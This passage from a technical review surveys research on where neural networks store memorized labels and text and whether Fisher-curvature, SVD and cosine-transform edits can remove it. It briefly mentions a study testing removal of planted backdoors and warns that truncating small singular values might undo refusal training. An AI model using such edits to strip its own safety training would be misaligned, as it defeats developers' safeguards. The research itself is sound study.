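The model's recall of the wrong labels falls almost to zero, but on CIFAR-10 it also loses the correct answers for about 9 percent of the correctly labeled images. Most of these images were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. According to Feldman's theory, a model needs to memorize unusual examples of this kind. Giving more neurons to general features preserved some of the correct answers but also more of the planted wrong labels. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs, raising the general share from 10 to 60 percent of neurons increased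 accuracy on the correctly labeled images from 86.9 to 95.0 percent and recall of the planted labels from 2.8 to 6.9 percent.

### Cutting along the Fisher spectrum

Example-tied dropout fixes where memorization will occur before training starts, so it provides little evidence about where memorization occurs in an ordinary network. Bernstein and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, then used the Fisher spectrum to look for a separation.

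Both experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. One added 500 images of random noise, each with a random label, and the other gave 10 percent of the photographs a wrong label. Each network learned its training data perfectly, including the noise images or wrong labels.

For one layer at a time, they then computed the Fisher information and kept only the part of the weights that lies along its top k eigenvectors:

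$$w_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(u_j^{\top}w\right)u_j$$

Here w is the layer's weights written as one long list, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the eigenvectors in order of decreasing curvature. When k = 0, the layer's weights are all zero, and when every eigenvector is included, they return to their original values. If general ability depends on the high-curvature eigenvectors and memorization on the low-curvature ones, then as k grows, accuracy on ordinary photographs should recover before accuracy on the planted images.

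With only about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, the network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30 percent of the noise images their planted labels, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so roughly nine-tenths of the directions were barely needed for ordinary photographs. Relative to its accuracy before the edit, the network did as well on new photographs as on those from the training set.

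The separation disappeared in the last layer, where accuracy on the noise images rose together with accuracy on the photographs, and no value of k kept one without the other. By that layer, the network seems to process both kinds of image the same way.

The planted labels may still be stored in later layers, even though editing the first layer worked. That edit changes the input to every later layer, so the noise images may no longer reach the later weights in a form that produces those labels. Briefly retraining the edited network would help show whether the edit removed the labels or only blocked access to them.

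Photographs with wrong labels are a harder test because they look like correctly labeled ones. The result depended on the data used to compute the Fisher information. In a layer near the end of the network, the cut separated planted labels from general ability when the sample contained only correctly labeled photographs, and it restored some of the true labels. The separation was weaker when the sample included the mislabeled photographs. When the team edited all layers together, the cut worked with the clean sample but failed to separate the two with the mixed sample. Each memorized example tends to have sharp curvature, so when such examples make up 10 percent of the sample, they can probably raise the average curvature along the directions they share toward the top of the range.

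The best results therefore required knowing which examples had wrong labels. Bernstein and colleagues knew this because they had planted the wrong labels. A developer editing a large language model would need something comparable, such as a sample of text known to be free of whatever the edit is meant to remove.

Even with a clean sample, the cut removes memorized material as a group, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that it can't make a network forget one chosen example. They also tried a variant for single images, which computes the Fisher information on one training image and deletes the *top* eigenvectors, the directions to which that image is most sensitive. The network became more likely to misclassify noise images than ordinary ones, and mislabeled photographs reverted to their true labels more often than they kept the planted ones. Most other images were barely affected. Deleting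 nine eigenvectors for a mislabeled photograph left accuracy across all the mislabeled photographs at 99.8 percent. But the same edit for a noise image lowered accuracy across all the noise images from 100 to 75.6 percent, which suggests that the network uses some shared mechanisms to classify them. This variant comes closer to targeted removal, but it requires the image to be forgotten, and it takes the directions from that image's own spectrum rather than from the bottom of the average spectrum.

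Work on image generators also suggests that averages are a poor guide to individual examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. The average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them, but the curvature of a single image did not predict how often a model would reproduce it.

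Bernstein and colleagues also tested memorization of rules, which are more abstract than labels. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. In a simplified version, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12), followed by a 5, and the right answer would be 15. In the actual experiment, each input was five numbers and each rule was a weighted sum of them. When training used only a small set of rules, the transformers first learned to infer new rules from the prompt, then gradually memorized the training rules and got worse at new ones.

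Cutting the low end of the Fisher spectrum in one component, the feed-forward layer of the second of three blocks, partly reversed this. The cut closed roughly half the gap to the best performance on new rules reached during training, and it worsened performance on the memorized rules. So the ability to handle new rules had partly survived, and memorization had been interfering with it. In all the other components, the cut made the model worse on both new and memorized rules. Finding the component where it helped required tests on new rules.

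The barcode model, the linear regression that Bernstein and colleagues solved exactly, helps to explain why deleting something after training differs from never having learned it. When the regression uses both informative features and barcodes, its weights on the informative features are

$$\hat\Theta_s=\left(\tilde Y-\hat\Theta_z Z\right)S^{\top}\left(SS^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where S holds the informative features of the training examples, Z their barcodes and Ỹ their partly wrong labels, while Θ̂_z is the fitted weights on the barcodes. In words, the informative features are fitted to whatever the barcodes leave unexplained. Setting the barcode weights to zero afterward doesn't redo that fit. Suppose a barcode has a weight of 0.5 and happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with an informative feature in the training data, with both features having a variance of 1. The informative feature's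 weight then differs by 0.05 from what it would have been without the barcode, and the difference remains after the deletion. In this model deletion still improves predictions on average, but the result is not quite the model that training without barcodes would have produced.

These results all come from small networks, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change in larger ones. Their analysis also leaves out interactions between layers.

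### Wrong labels in text classifiers

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) ran layer tests on four small language models, each with 12 layers. They fine-tuned the models on 12 text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, with wrong labels on 15 percent of the training examples.

Unusually, Dankers and Titov first checked whether their methods could find memorization in a known place. They trained models in which only two layers could change while learning the task with wrong labels, then tested whether each method could identify those layers. Methods that replace a layer, either with the same layer from a correctly trained model or by retraining it on correct examples, were nearly always right. Methods that measured gradients or trained a separate classifier to read the model's internal states ranked a correct layer first only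 a little over 60 percent of the time. Dankers and Titov caution that this check suited the replacement methods because it also worked layer by layer.

In models where every layer could learn, replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15 percent of the memorization. For the two tasks studied most closely, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. As a mislabeled text passed through the network, its internal representation shifted gradually from its true class toward the incorrect class it was labeled with.

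This fits the Maini team's results better than the older idea that the last layers memorize. It also means that a change in the predicted label is weak evidence of erasure, because an edit to one layer can interrupt the drift late enough to change the label while leaving most of the earlier steps in place.

### Sentences planted in language models

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether five search methods could find the neurons in which they had planted a sentence. For each sentence, they picked 0.1 or 1 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence. The sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended.

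The best method learns an on-off switch for each neuron, keeping as few neurons on as possible while still letting the model recite the sentence. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, 0.1 percent of neurons had been trained to store the sentence. When the method selected 0.1 percent of neurons, it found 46 percent of the trained ones, and when it selected 0.5 percent, it found 82 percent. This clearly beats random guessing, which would find 0.1 and 0.5 percent. But only about one in six neurons in the larger selection was a trained one, so deleting the whole selection would remove most of the target along with many unrelated neurons.

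In their other experiment, Chang and colleagues tested passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so the team switched off the neurons each method selected and measured the effect. With 0.5 percent of Pythia-6.9B's neurons off, the best method cut the model's accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. Perplexity on random text rose by only 0.52, so a check of general ability alone would have missed most of the damage to the other memorized passages.

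In the older model GPT-2 XL, the damage tended to affect related passages. Switching off the neurons for one postal address hurt the recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the search method was imprecise or the model uses shared neurons for related passages. If the neurons are shared, no search method could find a set that belongs to one passage alone. Some sharing within a subject might even help someone who wants to remove all of it, as long as the sharing doesn't extend to neighboring subjects.

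*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later tested these methods on small models with planted noise and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behavior), and reported a tradeoff between speed and effectiveness for most of the earlier methods. The paper's new method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures. *LACUNA* (2026) plants information to test unlearning methods. Its models learn the personal details of invented people, who are divided into six groups, and training on each group changes only the set of weights assigned to it. A precise unlearning method should change the weights assigned to the group whose details it is meant to remove.

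Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, did not restrict which weights could store the memorized text, whereas planting a sentence in chosen weights makes it local by design. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on almost identical data, except that one copy also saw certain new passages at regular intervals. The other copy shows what the model would have done without the memorization, which is normally impossible to observe.

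In one experiment, researchers planted natural passages from the internet in the models' training data, along with shuffled versions of the same passages. The models generally memorized less of the shuffled text. If memorization worked like a lookup table, the shuffled passages should have been at least as easy to store, because their strange word sequences would make them easy to identify. Later checkpoints, which were better at predicting language in general, also memorized more from the same number of repetitions.

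*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in Pythia-1B happens early in training. This and the finding from Huang and colleagues can both be true, because the first concerns when a model memorized passages in its own training data, while Huang and colleagues measured how readily a model at a given stage memorizes a new passage. Even a model that memorizes poorly could memorize a passage early in training if it appears thousands of times.

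Huang's team then found that the untouched copy correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in memorized passages. Many of the other tokens depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, sorting text that models can reproduce into passages they recall and passages they guess. Removing only what was unique to a passage might therefore leave a model able to produce a good part of it.

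To test how much recitation depends on general capability, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model trained on a passage into the one that wasn't. In one version they copied a component's output. In another they copied only its input and let the second model's own weights compute the output. In most layers, copying the input was more than half as effective as copying the output at producing the next memorized token, so much of the effect came from weights that had never been trained on the passage. In a few early layers it was only about 30 percent as effective, which makes those layers the most likely place for information specific to the passage. Copying from a single location almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row.

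They conclude that verbatim memorization will be very difficult to suppress without making the model worse. The experiments support a narrower claim, because a model can use general mechanisms for most of a recitation and still depend on a small, specific link that someone could cut. Merullo and colleagues later suppressed much of the recitation in language models with modest damage to many other abilities, which would be surprising if recitation and general ability were inseparable.

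The experiments show more convincingly that a removal can easily look complete when it isn't. Huang and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to a small model that could continue certain 50-token prompts with another 50 memorized tokens. They then varied each prompt by moving its start or end or by replacing words with similar ones. After two of the methods, the model could still recite 22 percent of the passages in full from the original prompts and 56 percent from the variants. The third method, which switches off neurons, resisted the variants better but often left the model repeating itself. Scoring favored the variants because it took the best result from about 1,000 attempts per passage, but anyone trying to extract the text could make as many.

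### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", they used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original internal state one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer "Seattle", that layer carries the information.

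They then edited the same facts at different layers, usually by replacing the true answer with a false one. At the layer where the standard editing method normally works, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was about zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

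Hase and colleagues also tested erasing a fact, which might match tracing better than overwriting it does, and three other variants. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in edit success. They suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override information that has built up in several others.

An override can correct an error, but it is a poor way to remove a secret, because the original information may still be in the other layers. The result also complicates the evidence from spectral edits. If deleting some directions stops a model from reciting a text, those directions matter for recitation, but the text may be stored elsewhere. Even knowing exactly where memorized text is stored would not necessarily show the best place to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) have since studied this question in unlearning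 methods that change only selected parts of a model. They consider the effectiveness of those methods uncertain, because earlier evaluations did not test the tradeoff between forgetting and retention thoroughly enough.

### From random labels to meaningful knowledge

Planted random labels are good for testing methods because the experimenter knows exactly what the model memorized and what the right answer would have been. A method that can't separate random labels from general ability in a small network is unlikely to separate anything subtler in a large one. Experiments with random labels also rule out some simple theories, such as the idea that all memorization is in the last layers.

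Mislabeled examples are probably too easy to remove to be a good stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A wrong label contradicts what the network has learned from other examples, so removing it can improve the network. With example-tied dropout, for instance, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. Correct knowledge of virology is consistent with the rest of biology and helps the model answer other questions, so deleting it offers no such gain. The general patterns that restore the label "frog" after a memorized wrong label is removed could also restore some of the virology.

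Maini and colleagues also ran the experiment with correctly labeled but unusual images instead of mislabeled ones. When they retrained any single layer without those images, the network still classified all of them correctly. With randomly labeled images, this result shows that other layers hold the memorized answers. But the retrained layer might also have learned to classify the unusual images from ordinary ones, so it is harder to tell where they are memorized, or whether the network needed to memorize them.

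How a model stores an example also seems to depend on the example's meaning. Bernstein's team could separate noise images from photographs more cleanly than mislabeled photographs from other photographs, and Huang's team found that natural text was easier to memorize than the same words shuffled. Both results suggest that the more planted material resembles the rest of the training data, the more it relies on mechanisms the model also uses for other examples. Dankers and Titov give the example of a sarcastic review, whose true label contradicts its literal wording. A model may have to memorize the review, but its label follows from a real pattern that other reviews share. Dankers and Titov can't guarantee that flipped labels behave the same way.

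A closer test would train a model on invented facts, some of which follow from each other and some from ordinary science, and then try to remove them without harming the model's knowledge of the science. *LACUNA* comes closer to this by giving each invented person several linked details. But a model's other knowledge wouldn't help it work out an invented person's phone number, whereas general biology helps a great deal with virology.

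## Cutting small singular values out of trained models

The best edits in the planted experiments depended on knowing what the network had memorized. A simpler spectral edit, which needs no such knowledge, deletes the components of a weight matrix's SVD with the smallest singular values. If the large singular values held general skills and the small ones held specific details, a model cut this way would lose the details and keep the skills. Such cuts have helped one model recall rare facts and left others unable to predict ordinary text, depending on which matrices researchers cut and how they measured the result.

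### Deleting most of one matrix

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A LASER edit removes the smallest singular values from a single matrix in one layer, with no further training. To find a good edit, the researchers vary the matrix type, the layer and the fraction of singular values kept. They try many such edits on a fifth of a test's questions and score the best one on the remainder. The language model GPT-J has 28 layers, so trying nine cut sizes on both feed-forward matrices of each layer already makes 504 candidates.

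In GPT-J, removing most of the components of the attention matrices had little effect on accuracy. Cuts to feed-forward matrices in early layers lowered accuracy, but cuts from about layer 20 onward raised it. The gains were largest for the first of the two feed-forward matrices. Many matrices could lose well over 90 percent of their components before accuracy fell.

| Test | GPT-J, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
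|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| Bios Gender (guessing gender from a biography) | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| Epistemic Reasoning (logic about beliefs) | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

Combining cuts in several layers raised GPT-J's CounterFact score further, to 29.2 percent. The newly correct answers were mostly facts that seldom appear in the training data. The hoped-for ordering predicts the opposite, that deleting small components would lose rare facts. Rare facts were among the first things lost when Merullo and colleagues deleted directions of low curvature. The search for cuts favored those that helped with CounterFact, so the GPT-J result doesn't show that small components never hold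 rare facts. But it does show that components with small singular values are not the same part of a model as directions of low curvature.

Sharma and colleagues also ran GPT-J with only the small components of the matrix, on questions the model got right only after the cut. It answered with common words such as "the" and "of", or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. The researchers suggest that a matrix can hold several conflicting answers, which blend into a generic word when all the components are present.

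The claim in the paper's subtitle, that the cuts improve reasoning, is less certain. GPT-J's accuracy on Bios Gender rose by 26.6 points, but its loss on the same test got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. The result on Epistemic Reasoning looks even more doubtful. The test has two possible answers, and before any cut GPT-J and the much smaller RoBERTa both score exactly 37.1 percent, which suggests that each model gives the same answer every time. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) chooses the matrix to cut by how its components affect the model's activations. This raises GPT-J's score to 62.8 percent, but a model that always gave the other answer would score about 62.9 percent.

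In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) sped up the search by calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in each singular value. They found that 100 examples were enough to choose a good cut, and they argue this is because adapting to a test depends mainly on its prompting style. If they are right, much of the gain comes from matching the expected form of answer and has little to do with separating knowledge from ability.

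### Competition from the word "the"

A follow-up study, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), gives a more specific account of what the cuts remove. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 49.9 percent to "the" and 7.9 percent to "Spain". After a LASER cut, "the" fell to 2.7 percent and "Spain" rose to 30.0 percent. The uncut model already contained the answer, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain" and produced "Spain" when the prompt was changed to "Madrid is located in the country of".

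Chen and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers tend to learn simple word associations, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers work out answers from the rest of the prompt. They tested this on a two-layer transformer with an artificial task. After a trigger token, the next token was equally likely to be a fixed noise token or a target that the model could find earlier in the sequence. The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with about 98 percent probability.

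They also analyzed a model without feed-forward layers, where a single matrix has to store both kinds of association. A small example shows how the SVD can pull them apart. Suppose a matrix assigns these scores to the next word:

| Input | "Spain" | "France" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 2.55 | −4.00 | 1.45 |
| Paris | −4.00 | 2.55 | 1.45 |

A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For Madrid, this gives "Spain" 75 percent and "the" 25 percent. The SVD has two pieces. The larger, with singular value 6.55, holds the difference between Madrid and Paris, and the smaller, at 2.51, holds what they have in common, including the tendency to predict "the". Deleting the smaller piece changes Madrid's scores to 3.28, −3.28 and 0 and raises the probability of "Spain" to 96 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that long training leads to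 this arrangement in a model with two inputs and a noise rate between 20 and 40 percent.

In this example, the small component holds the general pattern and the large one holds the specific facts. A large singular value means that the matrix responds strongly to some difference between inputs, and distinguishing Madrid from Paris can require a stronger response than applying the general pattern to both.

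The benefit shrinks when the prompt makes the task clearer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a LASER cut raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, the cut lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7 to 82.3 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0 to 53.8 percent. Eight examples probably show the model what kind of answer to give, which leaves less for the cut to improve.

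### Comparing trained weights with random ones

To find out which singular values training has changed, it helps to know what they would look like without training. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, take this baseline from random matrix theory. If a large m-by-n matrix (with m no greater than n) contains independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that nearly all its singular values lie between

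$$\nu_-=s\sqrt{n}\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+=s\sqrt{n}\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

In a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the singular values start out between 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n. If one of them is 0.2 times s√n after training, the matrix must have changed. Unusually small singular values can therefore be a sign of training, as unusually large ones can. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a small singular value could have been there before training.

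Staats and colleagues compared the weights of three language models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B, with this baseline. Many matrices had singular values above the baseline's upper limit, and several, mostly in the feed-forward layers, also had some below its lower limit. The researchers then checked whether the input patterns of the components outside these limits matched the main axes along which the layer's activations vary. In one BERT matrix, components at both ends of the spectrum overlapped by more than 0.5 with one of those axes, whereas two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.04. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the match for components with small singular values developed mainly in the later stages of training.

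Staats and colleagues tested the importance of singular values directly by deleting them. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type in every layer of Pythia, and measured perplexity on text from books. Deleting the largest tenth did serious damage in every type of matrix. In three of the four types of attention matrix, deleting smaller values did less damage, which suits compression. The fourth type, which produces the attention layer's output, resembled a random matrix and was less sensitive overall. But in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

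A component can resemble the random baseline and still be necessary. In a side experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. From those two layers in each network, they then deleted components accounting for 80 percent of the sum of the singular values. The ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 53.5 to about 50 percent, but the partly frozen network's fell from 46 percent to chance because its later layers had learned to rely on details of a random signal.

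### Why both results can be right

Staats and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning explains the disagreement with LASER, which Sharma and colleagues tested on models without additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but deleting it afterward sharply reduced accuracy. According to the abstract of the later published version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

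This can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia model whose perplexity worsened had not been fine-tuned either. The BERT comparison is also uneven, since fine-tuning can repair the damage from a cut made before it but not from one made afterward. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when truncating a finished assistant. Developers often use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Staats and colleagues caution, though they didn't test it, that deleting small singular values could undo such training.

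A better explanation is that the two teams cut different things and measured different outcomes. A typical LASER edit changes one late feed-forward matrix, chosen from hundreds of candidates because it improves the score on a particular test. Staats and colleagues cut the same tenth of the singular values from every layer, and they reported the results for all ten tenths. They also measured perplexity, which depends on every word in a text. The two studies agree on that measure, since LASER cuts raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. A model that is less likely to predict "the" after "in" gets more quiz questions right but predicts ordinary prose a little worse.

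Cutting every matrix by the same proportion does far more harm. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), such a cut reduced Llama 2 7B to 90 percent of its original size, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 26.0 to 3.4 percent. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell only from 78.1 to 67.7 percent. Similarly, *Beyond Variance* (2026) found that compressing a model by keeping the directions in which activations vary most preserved grammar better than factual recall.

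These results are the best support in this line of work for the idea that cutting small singular values removes facts before general capability. But the same cut to Llama 2 lowered MMLU from 41.3 to 26.3 percent, barely above guessing, so it also destroyed much of the general capability that a targeted removal is supposed to preserve. When the researchers let an algorithm choose how many components to keep in each matrix, a model of the same size scored 22.1 percent on the factual questions and 37.8 percent on MMLU. Much of the loss therefore came from cutting some matrices too deeply.

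### A network with only one task

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) describes a network whose singular values do separate useful components from useless ones. The network adds whole numbers modulo 113, so counting restarts at 0 after 112, and 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to solve the rest perfectly.

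Three of its four weight matrices needed only their 12 largest components for perfect accuracy, and the fourth needed 32. With only the remaining components, accuracy was 0.885 percent, the same as guessing among 113 answers.

The 12 components also have a clear meaning in the matrix that produces the output. The network represents each number as an angle on each of six dials, which turn at different speeds, and it adds numbers by adding their angles. Each dial needs a sine and a cosine, which makes 12 components. In the other matrices, the components mix several speeds, and Rangamani found no clear match between them and the dials.

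This network has only one task, which the large components hold, so there is no other task for the small ones to hold. Rangamani's result shows that SVD can separate a skill from leftover noise, which is easier than separating two skills or separating a skill from facts. It doesn't show where the network might have memorized its training examples, because the accuracy figures come from sums outside the training set.

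Deleting any one of the network's six dials left accuracy at 99.4 percent or higher, because the others could still produce the answer. Deleting all six one after another gave accuracies of 100, 100, 87.3, 28.3, 6.2 and 0.885 percent. A component with a clear role can therefore be a poor target for removal if others do the same job.

Training partly determines how much useful computation is concentrated in the large components. *SLORR* (2026) reports that a small language model's perplexity rose from 20.0 to 120.2 when plain SVD cut its main layers to 70 percent of their size. In a copy trained with a penalty that favors low-rank matrices, perplexity started slightly higher, at 20.8, but rose only to 24.6. The penalty makes small components more expendable, but it does not push knowledge of particular subjects into them.

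### What the singular values leave out

The cost of deleting a component depends on how the model uses it as well as on its size. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) derives the change in loss when only the singular values change. For deleting a single component i, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma_i^2\,h_i$$

where σ_i is the singular value and h_i is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that component. (The approximation works best for small changes to a model that has finished training, and deleting several components adds terms for their interactions.) Ranking by singular value is safe only if h_i is similar for all components or falls along with σ_i. In the earlier toy example, the piece with singular value 2 had 99 times the curvature of the piece with singular value 4, so deleting it costs about 25 times as much.

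Compression experiments show how much it matters to consider a layer's inputs when cutting singular values. *LACE-SVD* (2026) compared methods on four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. At 20 percent compression, plain SVD raised perplexity to between 18,192 and 159,627, while a method that also takes the layer's inputs into account kept it between 8.4 and 16.0. *AA-SVD* (2026) explains that storing k components of an m-by-n matrix takes k(m + n) numbers, so a square matrix compressed to 80 percent of its size keeps only 40 percent of its components. Both methods worked to the same size limit, so the depth of the cut alone doesn't explain plain SVD's much higher perplexity.

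Deleting a matrix's smallest singular directions can harm a model more than deleting random ones. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, deleting the smallest 5, 10 or 20 percent of the matrix's singular directions raised the loss more than deleting the same number at random.

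A direction with a small singular value can still matter to predictions, because a singular value counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible ones. Suppose that "cup" and "glass" are equally likely to come next. A change that moves the scores of all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary by 0.1, some up and some down, has a squared size of 500 but can shift the odds between "cup" and "glass" to 1.2 to 1 at most. A change that raises "cup" by 1 and lowers "glass" by 1 has a squared size of only 2 but shifts the odds to 7.4 to 1. When Xu ranked directions by their expected effect on predictions instead of by singular value, deleting the lowest 10 or 20 percent did less damage than a random cut in all ten models.

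Singular-value truncation can show that a model does as well or better on a particular test without certain components, but not that those components hold specific knowledge. Because singular values don't depend on the model's inputs, truncation alone can't target a subject. Unlearning methods that use SVD therefore add a forget set to choose what to remove. Merullo and colleagues use plain SVD only as a comparison for an editing method that ranks directions by curvature.

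## Frequency transforms of the weights themselves

A frequency transform of a weight matrix depends on the order in which the matrix lists its neurons, unlike singular values, because it ranks components by how quickly the weights change from one position to the next. Some researchers have used such transforms to build new models from old ones or to combine several models. Their results are good, but they disagree about which frequencies hold general knowledge.

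### The cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes a list of n weights as a sum of n waves. The slowest is a flat line, and the fastest changes sign at every step. The coefficient of wave k is

$$X_k=\alpha_k\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}w_j\cos\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)k}{2n}\right)$$

where w_j is the weight at position j and α_k is a scaling constant. The square of a coefficient is the energy at that frequency, and the energies add up to the sum of the squared weights.

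For the weights 1, 1, −1, −1, the slowest wave that isn't flat has 85.4 percent of the energy, the fastest has 14.6 percent and the other two have none. Keeping only the two slowest waves, including the flat one, and inverting the transform gives about 1.21, 0.50, −0.50, −1.21. This blurs the step in the middle, but every weight keeps its sign. JPEG compression works for much the same reason. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a few low frequencies hold most of a picture's energy.

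For a matrix, the transform runs along the rows and then along the columns. For a stack of matrices from successive layers, it can also run across the layers.

### Starting a new model from low frequencies

Shen and colleagues use the DCT to start a new model from a trained model of a different size. Their method, FRONT, stacks the matrices that do the same job across layers. In DeiT-Ti, an image classifier with 12 layers and internal states of 192 numbers, the attention output matrices form a block of 12 × 192 × 192 weights. FRONT then transforms the block along all three directions and keeps only the lowest fraction r of frequencies in each. With r = 0.5, about an eighth of the coefficients remain.

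FRONT then resizes the spectrum to fit the new model. For a model with half as many layers, it cuts the spectrum to six entries along the layer direction, and for a larger model it pads the spectrum with zeros. Inverting the transform gives the new model's starting weights. The whole process takes milliseconds, and the new model then trains as usual.

Shen and colleagues give several reasons to think that low frequencies carry general knowledge. When they fine-tuned a pretrained classifier on different tasks, the low-frequency part of its weights stayed close to the original, while the high-frequency part changed considerably. They also took equally large blocks of low, middle and high frequencies from DeiT-S and used each to initialize a DeiT-Ti, which is half as wide. The table gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet after 10 passes through the training data.

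| Starting weights | 4 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.7% | 48.3% |
| Low frequencies | 48.6% | 59.6% |
| Middle frequencies | 34.0% | 38.2% |
| High frequencies | 32.6% | 39.0% |

In a language experiment, they shrank BERT from 12 layers to 6 and halved its width, then fine-tuned the result on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It averaged 64.6, compared with 53.3 for a model that started from random weights.

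The low frequencies give a new model a useful start. The comparison between bands is harder to interpret because the middle and high frequencies did worse than random weights. If they had only lacked general knowledge, they should have done about as well as random weights. One likely reason is that a 192-by-192 matrix only has room for frequencies 0 to 191, so coefficients from 192 upward have to be moved into positions meant for lower frequencies. The resulting weights may resemble nothing in the source model. Resizing distorts the low frequencies less, but the high ones might still contain general knowledge that this procedure scrambles.

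Another experiment with FRONT suggests that the lowest frequencies are very useful but that the higher ones also help. With an 8-layer DeiT-Ti as the source, accuracy was 60.6 percent when FRONT kept only the lowest third of frequencies in each direction, about 4 percent of the coefficients, and 66.2 percent when it kept all of them.

Shen and colleagues' proposal that low-frequency knowledge is independent of a model's size is also doubtful. A 4-layer DeiT-Ti initialized with low-frequency knowledge from DeiT-B, which is four times as wide, reached 29.3 percent, less than the 34.7 percent it reached from random weights. With 12 layers, it did better than from random weights, reaching 57.1 percent compared with 48.3 percent.

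Almost half of the average gain on GLUE comes from one task, judging how similar two sentences are, where the score rose from 17.3 to 54.2. Transferring only the normalization layers, which contain little more than a scale and a shift for each channel, produced about half the full gain, raising the average to 59.2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from well-chosen starting scales.

### Discarding the low frequencies of a change

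Zheng and Wang (2024) do almost the opposite in *FREE-Merging*, which aims to merge several fine-tuned copies of a model into one that can do all their tasks. A common approach is to add the copies' task vectors (the weight changes from fine-tuning) to the original model, but the changes interfere with one another.

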